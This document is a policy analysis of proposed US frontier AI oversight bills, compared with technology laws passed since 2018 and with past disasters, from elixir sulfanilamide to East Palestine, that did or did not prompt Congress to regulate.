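The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), is narrower. It would require the largest developers to be able to shut down a system that malfunctions, causes serious harm or escapes human control. They would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records for investigators, according to Lieu's office. These duties mostly help after something has gone wrong, and a shutdown switch is of little use if a model has already copied itself elsewhere.

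The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would go much further than the other bills by prohibiting the most capable systems.

The table compares the proposals that would let the government stop a particular model.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who checks the models | How the government could stop one | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Temporary emergency orders | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
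| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D), no Republicans | Independent verifiers | Power to block dangerous models | Leaves stronger ones in force |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Power to block releases, plus emergency halts | Leaves stronger ones in force |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D), no Republicans | Independent verifiers | By withholding approval | Leaves stronger ones in force |
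| Senate draft, September | Under negotiation by 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | In dispute | Power to block releases, subject to court challenge | Overrides them |

### Which provisions win votes, and whose?

Preemption has the clearest effect on who supports a bill. It attracted Rep. Jay Obernolte and appeals to some Democrats. Rep. Scott Peters of California backed the July bill partly because it would replace what he called a "fifty-state patchwork", according to Obernolte's office. But preemption drives away other Democrats. DLA Piper noted that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the June draft within hours.

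Some Republicans also oppose preemption. Rep. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards. A bill without preemption can therefore attract Republicans, though so far it has attracted only one. These numbers are small, and sponsoring a bill is not the same as voting for it, so they are only a rough guide to how the parties would divide on the floor.

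Republicans seem less opposed than one might expect to a government power to stop dangerous models. Three Republicans sponsored the July bill, which would have let the Commerce Secretary shut down a model's development, and Thune and Cruz were also discussing a blocking power. Under both proposals, the government has to justify stepping in, and the company can challenge the decision in court. MONITOR instead puts the burden on the developer, who needs approval before each release, and no Republican has signed on to it. This suggests that some Republicans will accept an emergency power to intervene but not a general requirement for approval.

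Government testing appeals to members who don't trust companies to choose their own examiners. Klobuchar had insisted that any deal involve government experts, and Maloy's support for SAFE suggests that a Republican can back government evaluators too. Maloy described them as "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work. Members who worry about a large new bureaucracy may prefer private verifiers. FAI argued that these verifiers would use the industry's own expertise, while Commerce would step in only when a risk was imminent.

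Limiting a bill to the biggest companies helps it gain support. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said he liked the July bill because it focused on a handful of companies and spared startups. As long as a regulator can lower the thresholds later, safety advocates give up little by accepting this limit, since those few companies build most of the models they worry about.

Developers are likely to resist liability and limits on the pace of research most strongly. Even Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded company, circulated a much milder draft bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the leaked text much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim favors strong regulation and so was likely to criticize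 the draft severely, but if the comparison is right, SAFE goes well beyond what even Anthropic was asking for.

The bill with the broadest support would therefore probably require disclosure and audits from a few large companies and give the government a narrow emergency power. Preemption would still be in dispute, but Trahan and Obernolte have not yet tried every compromise. Their June draft would have preempted a wide range of state laws for three years, and their July bill would preempt a narrow range permanently. Preempting a narrow range for three years would restrict the states less than either version, and it might be enough to regain Obernolte's support.

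## Which technology bills has Congress passed since 2018, and what did they share?

Since 2018, Congress has passed several laws that bind technology companies, four of which are useful for comparison with frontier AI oversight. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) of 2018 made websites liable for helping sex traffickers. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business or have the app barred from US app stores. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent. The GENIUS Act, also from 2025, regulates stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

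Two other efforts, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and the repeal or broad revision of Section 230, have drawn at least as much attention but have not become law. Section 230 is the 1996 provision under which online services are not legally the publishers of what their users post.

### The four that passed

FOSTA came out of an 18-month Senate investigation of online trafficking that focused on Backpage.com, a classified advertising site, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Internet companies opposed the Senate version at first. In September 2017 their trade group, the Internet Association, testified that the bill could lead websites to do less monitoring for trafficking (Next TV's *Computer Cos. to Hill*). About six weeks later the group changed sides, after senators agreed to changes that it said would "protect good actors" (Internet Association's *Statement In Support Of The Bipartisan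 Compromise*). Arab News' *US Internet firms back bill to fight online sex trafficking* (2017) called this a sharp reversal. The House passed the bill 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2, and President Trump signed it in April 2018, a year after its introduction. The law let state prosecutors bring some charges that Section 230 had blocked (LegiScan's *US HB1865*).

The TikTok law took only 50 days, but the idea was several years old. Courts had blocked a Trump executive order in 2020 and a Montana ban in 2023. Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part II)* (2024) compares half a dozen other bills introduced in the same Congress. The successful bill was introduced on March 5, 2024. It cleared committee 50 to 0 two days later and passed the House 352 to 65 on March 13 (Tech Policy Press' *Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*). President Biden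 had already said he would sign it (PBS's *Biden says he'll sign proposed TikTok ban if Congress passes it* (2024)).

The bill to make TikTok's parent company sell the app or face a ban stalled in the Senate, where some key members thought six months was too short for such a large sale. House Republicans extended the deadline to nine months, with three more if a sale was in progress, and attached the bill to a $95 billion foreign aid package. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18 on April 23 (WHYY's *Senate passes bill forcing TikTok’s parent company to sell or face ban* (2024)).

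The TikTok law shows that a president can stop enforcing a law after Congress passes it. An app store that kept carrying TikTok risked a penalty of up to $5,000 per US user (Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of TikTok* (2024)), or up to $850 billion for 170 million users. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump, back in office, ordered a halt to its enforcement, and the sale closed only in January 2026, about a year after the original deadline (Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026)). A president who dislikes an AI oversight law could also order a halt to its enforcement.

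Sens. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who later negotiated over frontier AI, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for it, as did Melania Trump. Meta, Google and other large platforms supported it, while civil liberties groups warned that people would use the removal process to censor lawful speech. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

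The GENIUS Act differs from the other bills because the industry it regulates had asked for it. Crypto companies wanted a clear legal status for stablecoins, and Trump wanted to sign the bill quickly. It still failed its first cloture vote, 48 to 49, in May 2025, when Democrats who had supported it in committee held out for changes. The Senate passed an amended version 68 to 30 in June, and the House followed in July, 308 to 122. Only approved issuers may offer stablecoins in the United States, and they must hold a dollar of safe reserves for every dollar of tokens. This is a form of licensing, which is also an option for AI law, and a Republican Congress enacted it in less than six months.

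### The two that stalled

KOSA has come close to passing more than once. Sens. Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal first introduced it in February 2022. Its central provision, a "duty of care", would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms to minors such as eating disorders and depression. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package that Biden supported, but the House never voted on it.

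In the following Congress the House wrote its own version, the KIDS Act, which would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" instead of a duty of care. A House committee approved it on a party-line vote in March 2026. The committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then agreed on a compromise that allowed stricter state laws and added privacy protections. On June 29 the House passed the compromise bill 267 to 117 under suspension of the rules, 11 votes more than the required two-thirds (Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026)).

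The compromise did not satisfy the Senate sponsors. Blumenthal had already called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026)). On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA itself (Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026)). Lawmakers had not agreed on a common text by October 9, when some were hoping for a deal in the lame-duck session (Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026)). Without a deal, both versions expire when the current Congress ends.

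Section 230 reform is much further from passage. Five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* in December 2025. It would repeal the provision two years after enactment, so that people harmed online could sue (Sen. Dick Durbin's office's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025)). The Commerce Committee held a hearing on changing Section 230 in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026)). The bill had not reached the floor when its sponsors held a press conference that spring. Asked there about its chances, Blumenthal, a cosponsor, said he would like to see KOSA come to the floor because it had stronger bipartisan support (Medill News Service).

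A narrower bill from Sens. Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, which would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it, has made more progress. By mid-November 2026, its text was in a package of amendments to the Senate's defense authorization bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

| Bill | From introduction to outcome | Final votes | Vehicle | President | Industry | State law |
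|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTA | 12 months, law in 2018 | House 388–25, Senate 97–2 | Its own bill | Trump signed it | Opposed, then backed a compromise | Gave states more power |
| TikTok law | 7 weeks, law in 2024 | House 360–58, Senate 79–18 | Foreign aid package | Biden in favor | TikTok opposed | A court had already blocked Montana's ban |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 11 months, law in 2025 | House 409–2, Senate unanimous consent | Its own bill | Trump in favor | Large platforms in favor | Left in place |
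| GENIUS Act | 5 months, law in 2025 | House 308–122, Senate 68–30 | Its own bill | Trump in favor | Strongly in favor | Partly displaced, but states may supervise smaller issuers |
| KOSA | Nearly 5 years, not law | Senate 91–3 in 2024, House 267–117 for its own version in 2026 | Its own bill, then larger packages | Biden in favor, Trump's White House open to a trade | Divided | House version lets states go further |
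| Section 230 repeal | 1 year for the current bill, not law | None | Its own bill | Trump demanded it in 2020 | Opposed | Would expose platforms to more state claims |

### What set the successful bills apart?

Six cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they were chosen with their outcomes already known, which makes it easy to find a pattern that isn't there. The table omits the many narrow and popular bills that died in committee during the same years. The cases can still show that a supposed requirement is not strictly necessary, if a law passed without it, or not sufficient, if a bill met it and failed.

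**Narrow scope** is a fairly well-supported common factor. Each of the four laws dealt with one kind of content, one type of app ownership or one financial product. The CLARITY Act, a broader bill on crypto markets, passed the House on the same day as the GENIUS Act but got no Senate vote that year, although Trump and much of the same industry supported both. Narrow bills can also stall. One that would let people sue over AI-generated intimate images passed the Senate in January 2026, but Mollenkamp reported in November that the House had not taken it up.

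The frontier AI bills cover few companies but a wide range of risks. The bill requiring a shutdown switch and incident reports resembles the bills Congress has passed more than the SAFE AI Act does, which includes resident inspectors and limits on the pace of research.

Sympathetic victims only partly explain which bills passed. FOSTA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act had them, but so does KOSA, which has not become law even though its supporters include parents of children who died. The GENIUS Act passed without any. Whether the harm has an obvious remedy probably matters more. A platform can take down a fake nude picture of a girl, but lawmakers disagree about what it should have done differently when a teenager becomes depressed. Frontier AI looks more like the second case, because even people who are equally alarmed disagree about who should test the models and what results they should have to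 achieve.

Only the TikTok law targeted a foreign adversary. In the frontier AI debate, concern about China mostly helps opponents of oversight. Congress could present the TikTok law as protecting Americans from a Chinese-owned company, whereas an oversight law would restrict American companies that compete with Chinese ones. Supporters could argue that tighter security would keep China from stealing model weights, but that argument supports only the security provisions of these bills.

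**Presidential backing** looks close to necessary. All four laws had a president willing to sign them. They also passed with more than two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, enough to override a veto, but an override might have failed because some members vote for a bill when their president supports it. A candidate's opposition seems to matter less. Trump opposed banning TikTok during his 2024 campaign, yet House Republicans voted 197 to 15 for the bill that March (House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of March 13, 2024* (2024)).

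A president's support does not guarantee that a bill will pass, and Congress can sometimes overcome his opposition. Biden could not get KOSA through the House. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him. The clearest disadvantage of the frontier AI bills is that they did not have Trump's support as of September 2026, though his position may be open to bargaining. In June, the White House was negotiating over a package that would pass KOSA and other online safety measures in exchange for a three-year block on state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), which cites Axios.

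**Industry demand**, in the strict sense, explains only the GENIUS Act. The other cases suggest that Congress rarely acts against an industry united in opposition. The Internet Association came to support FOSTA, the big platforms accepted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and TikTok was a single company with few allies in Congress. By contrast, repealing Section 230 would threaten almost every online service.

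Not all frontier developers oppose regulation, but they have less reason than the crypto companies to want it. A stablecoin license gave issuers a legal standing they had lacked. OpenAI and Anthropic can already sell their models, so a federal license would offer them little except relief from state rules.

Attachment to a must-pass bill was decisive only for the TikTok law; the others didn't need it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act nearly became law as part of a year-end spending bill in December 2024, was dropped when that deal collapsed, and passed on its own a few months later. The defense bill could also carry AI provisions, but the TikTok bill had already won 352 votes in the House before Congress attached it to the aid package, whereas no frontier AI oversight bill has passed either chamber.

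State law was a smaller obstacle in these cases than it has been for AI. None of the four laws eliminated an existing set of state safety rules. The GENIUS Act, which displaced the most state law, let states keep supervising issuers with up to $10 billion in stablecoins if their rules were similar to the federal ones. That compromise would be hard to apply to AI because nearly all frontier developers are large. The KIDS Act may be a better model. It went from a party-line vote to a two-thirds majority within four months, after its sponsors changed it from barring stricter state rules to setting a minimum that states could exceed, though they made other concessions at the same time.

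### Is social media the precedent for AI?

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, warned after the November election that the debate over AI could end like the one over social media. That debate began after 2016 but never produced meaningful regulation from Congress, which left judges and juries to deal with the platforms, according to the summary of his column in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). In 2026, for example, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children. Newton thinks Democrats could repeat three mistakes: they have no agreed definition of "safe" AI, they have no fallback if a filibuster or veto stops them, and the groups that want regulation rarely talk to each other.

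Cruz, Cantwell, Blackburn and Blumenthal are central to the debates over both child safety and AI. The Senate's unpublished AI draft contained a duty of care, the same legal device that has divided the two chambers over KOSA. Preemption has also been a recurring issue for federal privacy bills. Cruz cancelled his AI markup that summer because child safety and AI compete for the same committee time.

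There are good reasons to think AI might turn out differently. Newton says the stakes are higher, the technology is moving faster, Democrats now have the votes, and the industry is asking for guardrails. The industry's request deserves some skepticism. Mark Zuckerberg publicly called for new internet rules in 2019, and Facebook later ran advertisements asking for them. Companies' general support for regulation means little until they endorse a particular text, as the Internet Association did with FOSTA.

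Free speech is a stronger reason, because rules for social media almost always affect what people can say or read. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression objected that the KIDS Act would let the government redesign the places where people speak, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation feared that it would push platforms into checking users' ages (Roll Call). A requirement to test whether a model can break into a bank's network raises fewer such problems, although developers could still challenge some disclosure rules as compelled speech. AI developers also have no equivalent of Section 230 that Congress would have to repeal before making them responsible for their models.

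Newton's account also leaves out the exceptions. Congress did regulate social media when a bill addressed one well-defined harm and the large platforms were willing to accept it. If AI follows that precedent, Congress will most likely pass a modest law, perhaps on incident reporting, and leave testing and the power to block releases for later.

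## When has a disaster pushed stalled regulation through Congress?

None of the technology laws Congress has passed since 2018 grew out of a single disaster. Several older safety laws did, or at least passed soon after one, so they are the obvious cases for testing the idea that Congress will regulate frontier AI only after something goes badly wrong.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a public problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Its definition also requires that officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. An industry usually knows about a problem long before the public does and can prepare its defense, but a sudden disaster removes that advantage.

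Attention alone doesn't produce a law. John Kingdon set out the standard account of what else it takes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on about 250 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy. Kingdon described three "streams" that mostly run separately, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, explain:

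- The problem stream contains the conditions that people think the government should do something about.
- The policy stream contains proposals. Specialists draft and revise these, often for years before anyone in power wants them.
- The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and changes in who holds the important offices.

A policy window is a short period when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and willing politicians are all present at once. The proposal generally has to exist beforehand, because attention often moves on before anyone can write one from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

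The theory is hard to prove wrong, because one can always say that the streams met if a law passes and that they didn't if it fails. It is more useful as a list of things to look for in each case, especially the bill's status the day before the disaster.

### Elixir sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug act

In the early 1930s a company could sell a new medicine in the United States without testing whether it was poisonous. Sen. Royal Copeland of New York introduced a bill to replace the weak 1906 drug law in June 1933. The Senate passed a version in 1935 and the House passed its own in June 1936, by 151 to 27. The two chambers then disagreed about whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Federal Trade Commission should police false advertising. Copeland wrote a last-minute compromise, which the House rejected by 190 to 70. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House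 did not act on it for the rest of the year. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the first bill, recounts this history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*.

That September the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company tested the product's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981) reports that more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. (Cavers, writing a year after the disaster, put the toll at between 73 and just over 90.) FDA inspectors were able to seize almost all of the 240 gallons because the label said "elixir", a word reserved for products containing alcohol, and this one had none. If Massengill had called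 it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

Copeland quickly introduced a separate bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government had found them safe. Congress added a similar clause to the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths.

Historians and participants disagree about how much the deaths mattered. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian, John Swann, says that "floundering" bills finally received serious attention. Cavers thought there was seldom any doubt that some law would pass. The industries feared losing their customers' goodwill if they defeated the bill, so they tried to weaken it instead. Cavers also doesn't describe a public outcry. *The New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five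 years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers admitted he was a biased judge, but he had seen the campaign from inside and wrote within months of its end.

In early 1938, Congress also gave the Federal Trade Commission the power over advertising in a separate law, which removed the dispute that had sunk the 1936 bill. Even after the deaths, apple growers, who worried about limits on pesticide residues, kept fighting for more power to challenge the government's rules in court.

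The disaster had a clearer effect on the law's contents. In 1933 the drafters had kept a system in which the FDA acted after a violation, and Cavers believed Congress would not have accepted anything as ambitious as licensing. After the deaths, the Senate passed, without debate, Copeland's bill for safety review before sale.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

Under the 1938 law, companies had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. Sen. Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought prices were too high. His 1961 bill also proposed closer FDA control of drug trials. Drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the Kennedy White House did not support it at first.

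Meanwhile, doctors in more than 40 countries were giving a sedative called thalidomide to patients, including pregnant women with morning sickness. In November 1961 a German pediatrician announced that it might be causing babies to be born with missing or shortened limbs, and an Australian obstetrician independently reached the same conclusion. Swann estimates 8,000 to 10,000 such cases worldwide. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug because the manufacturer's safety data were inadequate. The company had still given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for what it called clinical trials, and about 20,000 Americans took them, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links 17 such births in the United States to the drug. In about seven of those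 cases, the parents had brought the drug in from abroad.

For months this had no effect on Kefauver's bill. Helen Taussig, a cardiologist who had seen the affected babies in Europe, told Congress what was happening in the spring of 1962, but the press carried only a few short reports. In July, when the bill was in trouble, Kefauver and his staff gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to *The Washington Post*, which put it on the front page. On August 3, President Kennedy sent the Senate amendments to strengthen the bill, calling them "essential" in his *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Kennedy, 1962). Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and he signed it on October 10, less than three months after the article.

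Thalidomide hardly fits the definition of a focusing event, since officials had known about it for months. It became one when a senator who already had a bill arranged for the public to hear about it. Most of the harm had also happened in other countries, but a near miss in the United States was enough to move Congress because Kelsey's story made it easy to see how close the country had come to disaster.

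To get a law passed, Kefauver gave up much of his original program, including most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, as *Orphans in the Market* recounts. The final law required companies to prove that drugs were effective, and it ended the rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA failed to act within 60 days. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law to the thalidomide scare and not to Kefauver's three-year inquiry. It added that the leading drug companies would hardly notice the difference, because their standards were already high. The law was therefore easier for the strongest companies to accept than the bill they had fought.

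### Midair collisions and the Federal Aviation Act of 1958

On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Although no bill was ready, a study was already under way. President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, in February to plan for the jet age, when far more aircraft would fly at much higher speeds. Several agencies then controlled parts of the airspace, and military and civilian flights had no common controller.

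Curtis sent an interim report in April 1957, and by August Congress had created a temporary board to develop a modern traffic control system. His final report, in May 1957, called for a permanent aviation agency. The administration planned to propose one in January 1959, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*.

Two more collisions, both between an airliner and a military jet, brought that date forward. The first killed 49 people near Las Vegas on April 21, 1958, and the second killed 12 over Maryland on May 20. Members introduced bills in both chambers the next day. Eisenhower's aviation adviser went through the Senate bill line by line and proposed changes, most of which the committee accepted. Each chamber passed the bill by voice vote, and Eisenhower signed it on August 23, 94 days after its introduction.

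The Grand Canyon collision gets much of the credit for the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, but it happened 26 months before the act passed. The 1958 collisions brought the bill forward by about eight months, and the studies had given Congress something specific to pass. *Air Law*, a law review note on the act, says it took several tragedies to awaken Congress to the need for immediate action.

The act also required little of the airlines. The main difficulty was getting the Commerce and Defense Departments to give up some of their authority, which a president could settle in a meeting. The collisions produced quick agreement on a new agency but not on who should pay for it. Eisenhower wanted airspace users to pay more toward traffic control through fuel taxes. He asked three years in a row, but Congress did nothing and did not raise aviation taxes until 1970.

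### Enron, WorldCom and the 2008 crisis

Financial scandals show how much the speed of legislation can vary. Enron, an energy trading company that had hidden huge debts, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Congress had no comprehensive bill ready, although regulators had already tried to address part of the problem. In 2000, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed limiting the consulting that accounting firms did for companies they audited, but he settled for a weaker rule after the firms fought the proposal.

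The House passed a fairly mild bill from Rep. Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, in April 2002. A stricter one from Sen. Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, cleared committee on June 18, but its prospects were uncertain. One week later WorldCom, a telephone company, revealed that it had misreported $3.8 billion in expenses. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97 to 0 on July 15. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, eight months after Enron's bankruptcy but only five weeks after WorldCom's announcement. The act created a board to inspect auditors and required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts.

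The accounting firms, which had been among the most effective opponents of new rules, had lost much of their influence by then. A jury had convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice ten days before WorldCom's disclosure. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.)

Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system within three weeks of the failure of the bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, but it took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote the rules for the financial industry. The recession eliminated more than eight million jobs, which kept financial regulation in the news far longer than most accidents stay there. Banks and business groups lobbied against major parts of the bill throughout. It passed the House 237 to 192 and the Senate 60 to 39, with three Republican votes in each chamber. Of the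 five laws, it is the only one that Congress enacted over the sustained opposition of both the industry and the minority party. Democrats could pass it because they held the presidency and unusually large majorities in Congress.

### Disasters without a comparable law

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the accident dominated the news, and Democrats controlled both Congress and the White House. A presidential commission recommended replacing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with an agency under a single head. Congress kept the NRC but added emergency planning requirements to a 1980 law authorizing the agency's budget. Most of the changes came from the NRC, which already licensed reactors and could order plants to make them, and from a new body the industry set up to inspect its own plants.

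Equifax, a credit reporting company, disclosed in September 2017 that hackers had stolen Social Security numbers and other personal details. The breach affected about 147 million people. Lawmakers had introduced bills on data breaches since at least 2005, but they disagreed about whether a federal standard should override state ones. Less than seven weeks after the disclosure, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel a rule that would have made it easier for consumers to bring class actions against financial companies. Congress did make credit freezes free in May 2018, as part of a law whose main purpose was to loosen the Dodd-Frank rules for banks.

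In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had not agreed to share it. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress for two days in April, and senators introduced several privacy bills. The Federal Trade Commission later fined Facebook $5 billion, but by January 2025 Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

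The derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, is the hardest of these cases to explain. A Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals left the tracks on February 3, 2023. Officials ordered up to 2,000 people to evacuate, and news programs showed a column of black smoke over the town. Ohio's two senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican JD Vance, introduced a rail safety bill less than four weeks after the derailment. President Biden and Donald Trump, who was then out of office, both supported it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it 16 to 11 in May, but only two Republicans voted for it. Railroads objected to its rules on crew sizes and inspections, and John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, also opposed it. The bill never got a floor vote and expired in January 2025.

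| Event | Harm | State of the proposal | Outcome | Time to enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Had passed the Senate, stuck in the House | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 months |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | 17 US births, 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide | Before the Senate, short of support | Drug Amendments, October 1962 | Under 3 months from the front-page story |
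| Midair collisions, 1956 and 1958 | 128 deaths, then 61 | Study under way in 1956, detailed plan by 1958 | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | 26 months from the first collision, 3 from the last |
| Enron and WorldCom, 2001–02 | Two bankruptcies, with heavy losses for investors and staff | No comprehensive bill before Enron, one out of Senate committee before WorldCom | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 8 months from Enron, 5 weeks from WorldCom |
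| Financial crisis, 2008 | More than 8 million jobs lost | Separate proposals, no comprehensive bill | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 22 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No deaths | Main proposal came 7 months later | Emergency planning rules in a budget authorization | No comparable law |
| Equifax, 2017 | Data of about 147 million people | Breach bills since at least 2005 | Free credit freezes | No comparable law |
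| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Data of up to 87 million users | No agreed privacy bill | Hearings and a $5 billion fine | No comparable law |
| East Palestine, 2023 | Evacuation and chemical pollution | Bill introduced within 4 weeks | Cleared committee, then expired | No comparable law |

### What separates the two groups?

A drafted proposal seems to help a good deal, though it doesn't have to exist on the day of the disaster. Congress acted within three months of the thalidomide story, the Maryland collision and the WorldCom disclosure, and each time a text or a detailed plan was ready. After Lehman's failure, lawmakers had to start from scattered ideas and took nearly two years. But drafts alone are clearly not enough. Congress had had data breach bills for more than a decade when Equifax was breached, but they did not settle the main dispute, which was about state law.

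The same distinction matters for frontier AI, where the bills' sponsors still disagree about state law and about who should test the models. Both chambers passed the 1936 drug bill, but it failed over the similar question of which agency should police advertising. A disaster would make such disagreements more embarrassing, but Congress would still have to settle them.

Many of the successful cases involved visible harm with an obvious cause. Investigators could trace each death from the elixir to one ingredient in one company's product. It is much harder to show that a particular person suffered identity theft because of the Equifax breach, or that Cambridge Analytica changed anyone's vote. But an obvious cause was not enough to pass a law after the East Palestine derailment, where nobody doubted whose train had burned. The lack of immediate deaths may have mattered there, although Sarbanes-Oxley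 passed without any.

The cases differ more clearly in how much industry resisted. The better drug companies could accept the laws that resulted, the airlines gained a safer system at little cost, and the accountants had lost their credibility. The railroads could still hold enough Republican votes to block the bill in the Senate. Dodd-Frank is the exception because it passed despite industry resistance, but its sponsors needed almost the largest Senate majority of the past 40 years.

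Both the bills that passed and those that failed had committed sponsors. Vance and Brown pressed hard for the rail bill, which failed. In the five successful cases, the leading sponsors usually chaired a committee or subcommittee with power over the subject, as Kefauver, Sarbanes, Dodd and Frank all did. Vance was a first-year senator in the minority. A chair has a large practical advantage over other committed sponsors because a chair can hold hearings for years before a disaster and schedule a markup a week after it.

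Another difference is whether the government could respond without a new statute. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could impose new requirements under its existing powers. After Cambridge Analytica, the Federal Trade Commission could impose a fine that looked like a serious punishment. In 1937 the FDA had to rely on the wording of a label to act against the drug. An AI disaster in 2026 would have been closer to 1937, because no federal agency had a clear statutory power to keep an unsafe model off the market. This explains only part of the pattern, since financial regulators had extensive powers in 2008 and Congress still gave them more.

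### How often do disasters lead to laws?

Five of the nine cases above ended in a major law, but that share is not an estimate of how often disasters lead to laws, because the disasters behind famous laws are the easiest to find. Suppose 100 serious accidents led to ten laws. A historian who studied only those ten laws would find a disaster behind every one, even though the chance of a law after an accident was one in ten.

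Even in the successful cases, some disasters changed little at the time. According to Ballentine, the head of the FDA pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had already killed and blinded people. Those deaths had not led Congress to advance the drug bill. In aviation, a 1931 crash killed Knute Rockne, a celebrated football coach, and led to public calls for more federal oversight. A 1935 crash killed a sitting US senator. Congress did not pass the Civil Aeronautics Act until 1938, according to the FAA's own history.

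*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says that scholars commonly claim regulation follows crises. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event angers the public, and politicians respond with new rules. In capture theory, a competing account, industries get the regulation that suits them. The 1962 law fits parts of both accounts, since a scandal led Congress to pass it and the leading companies could accept the result.

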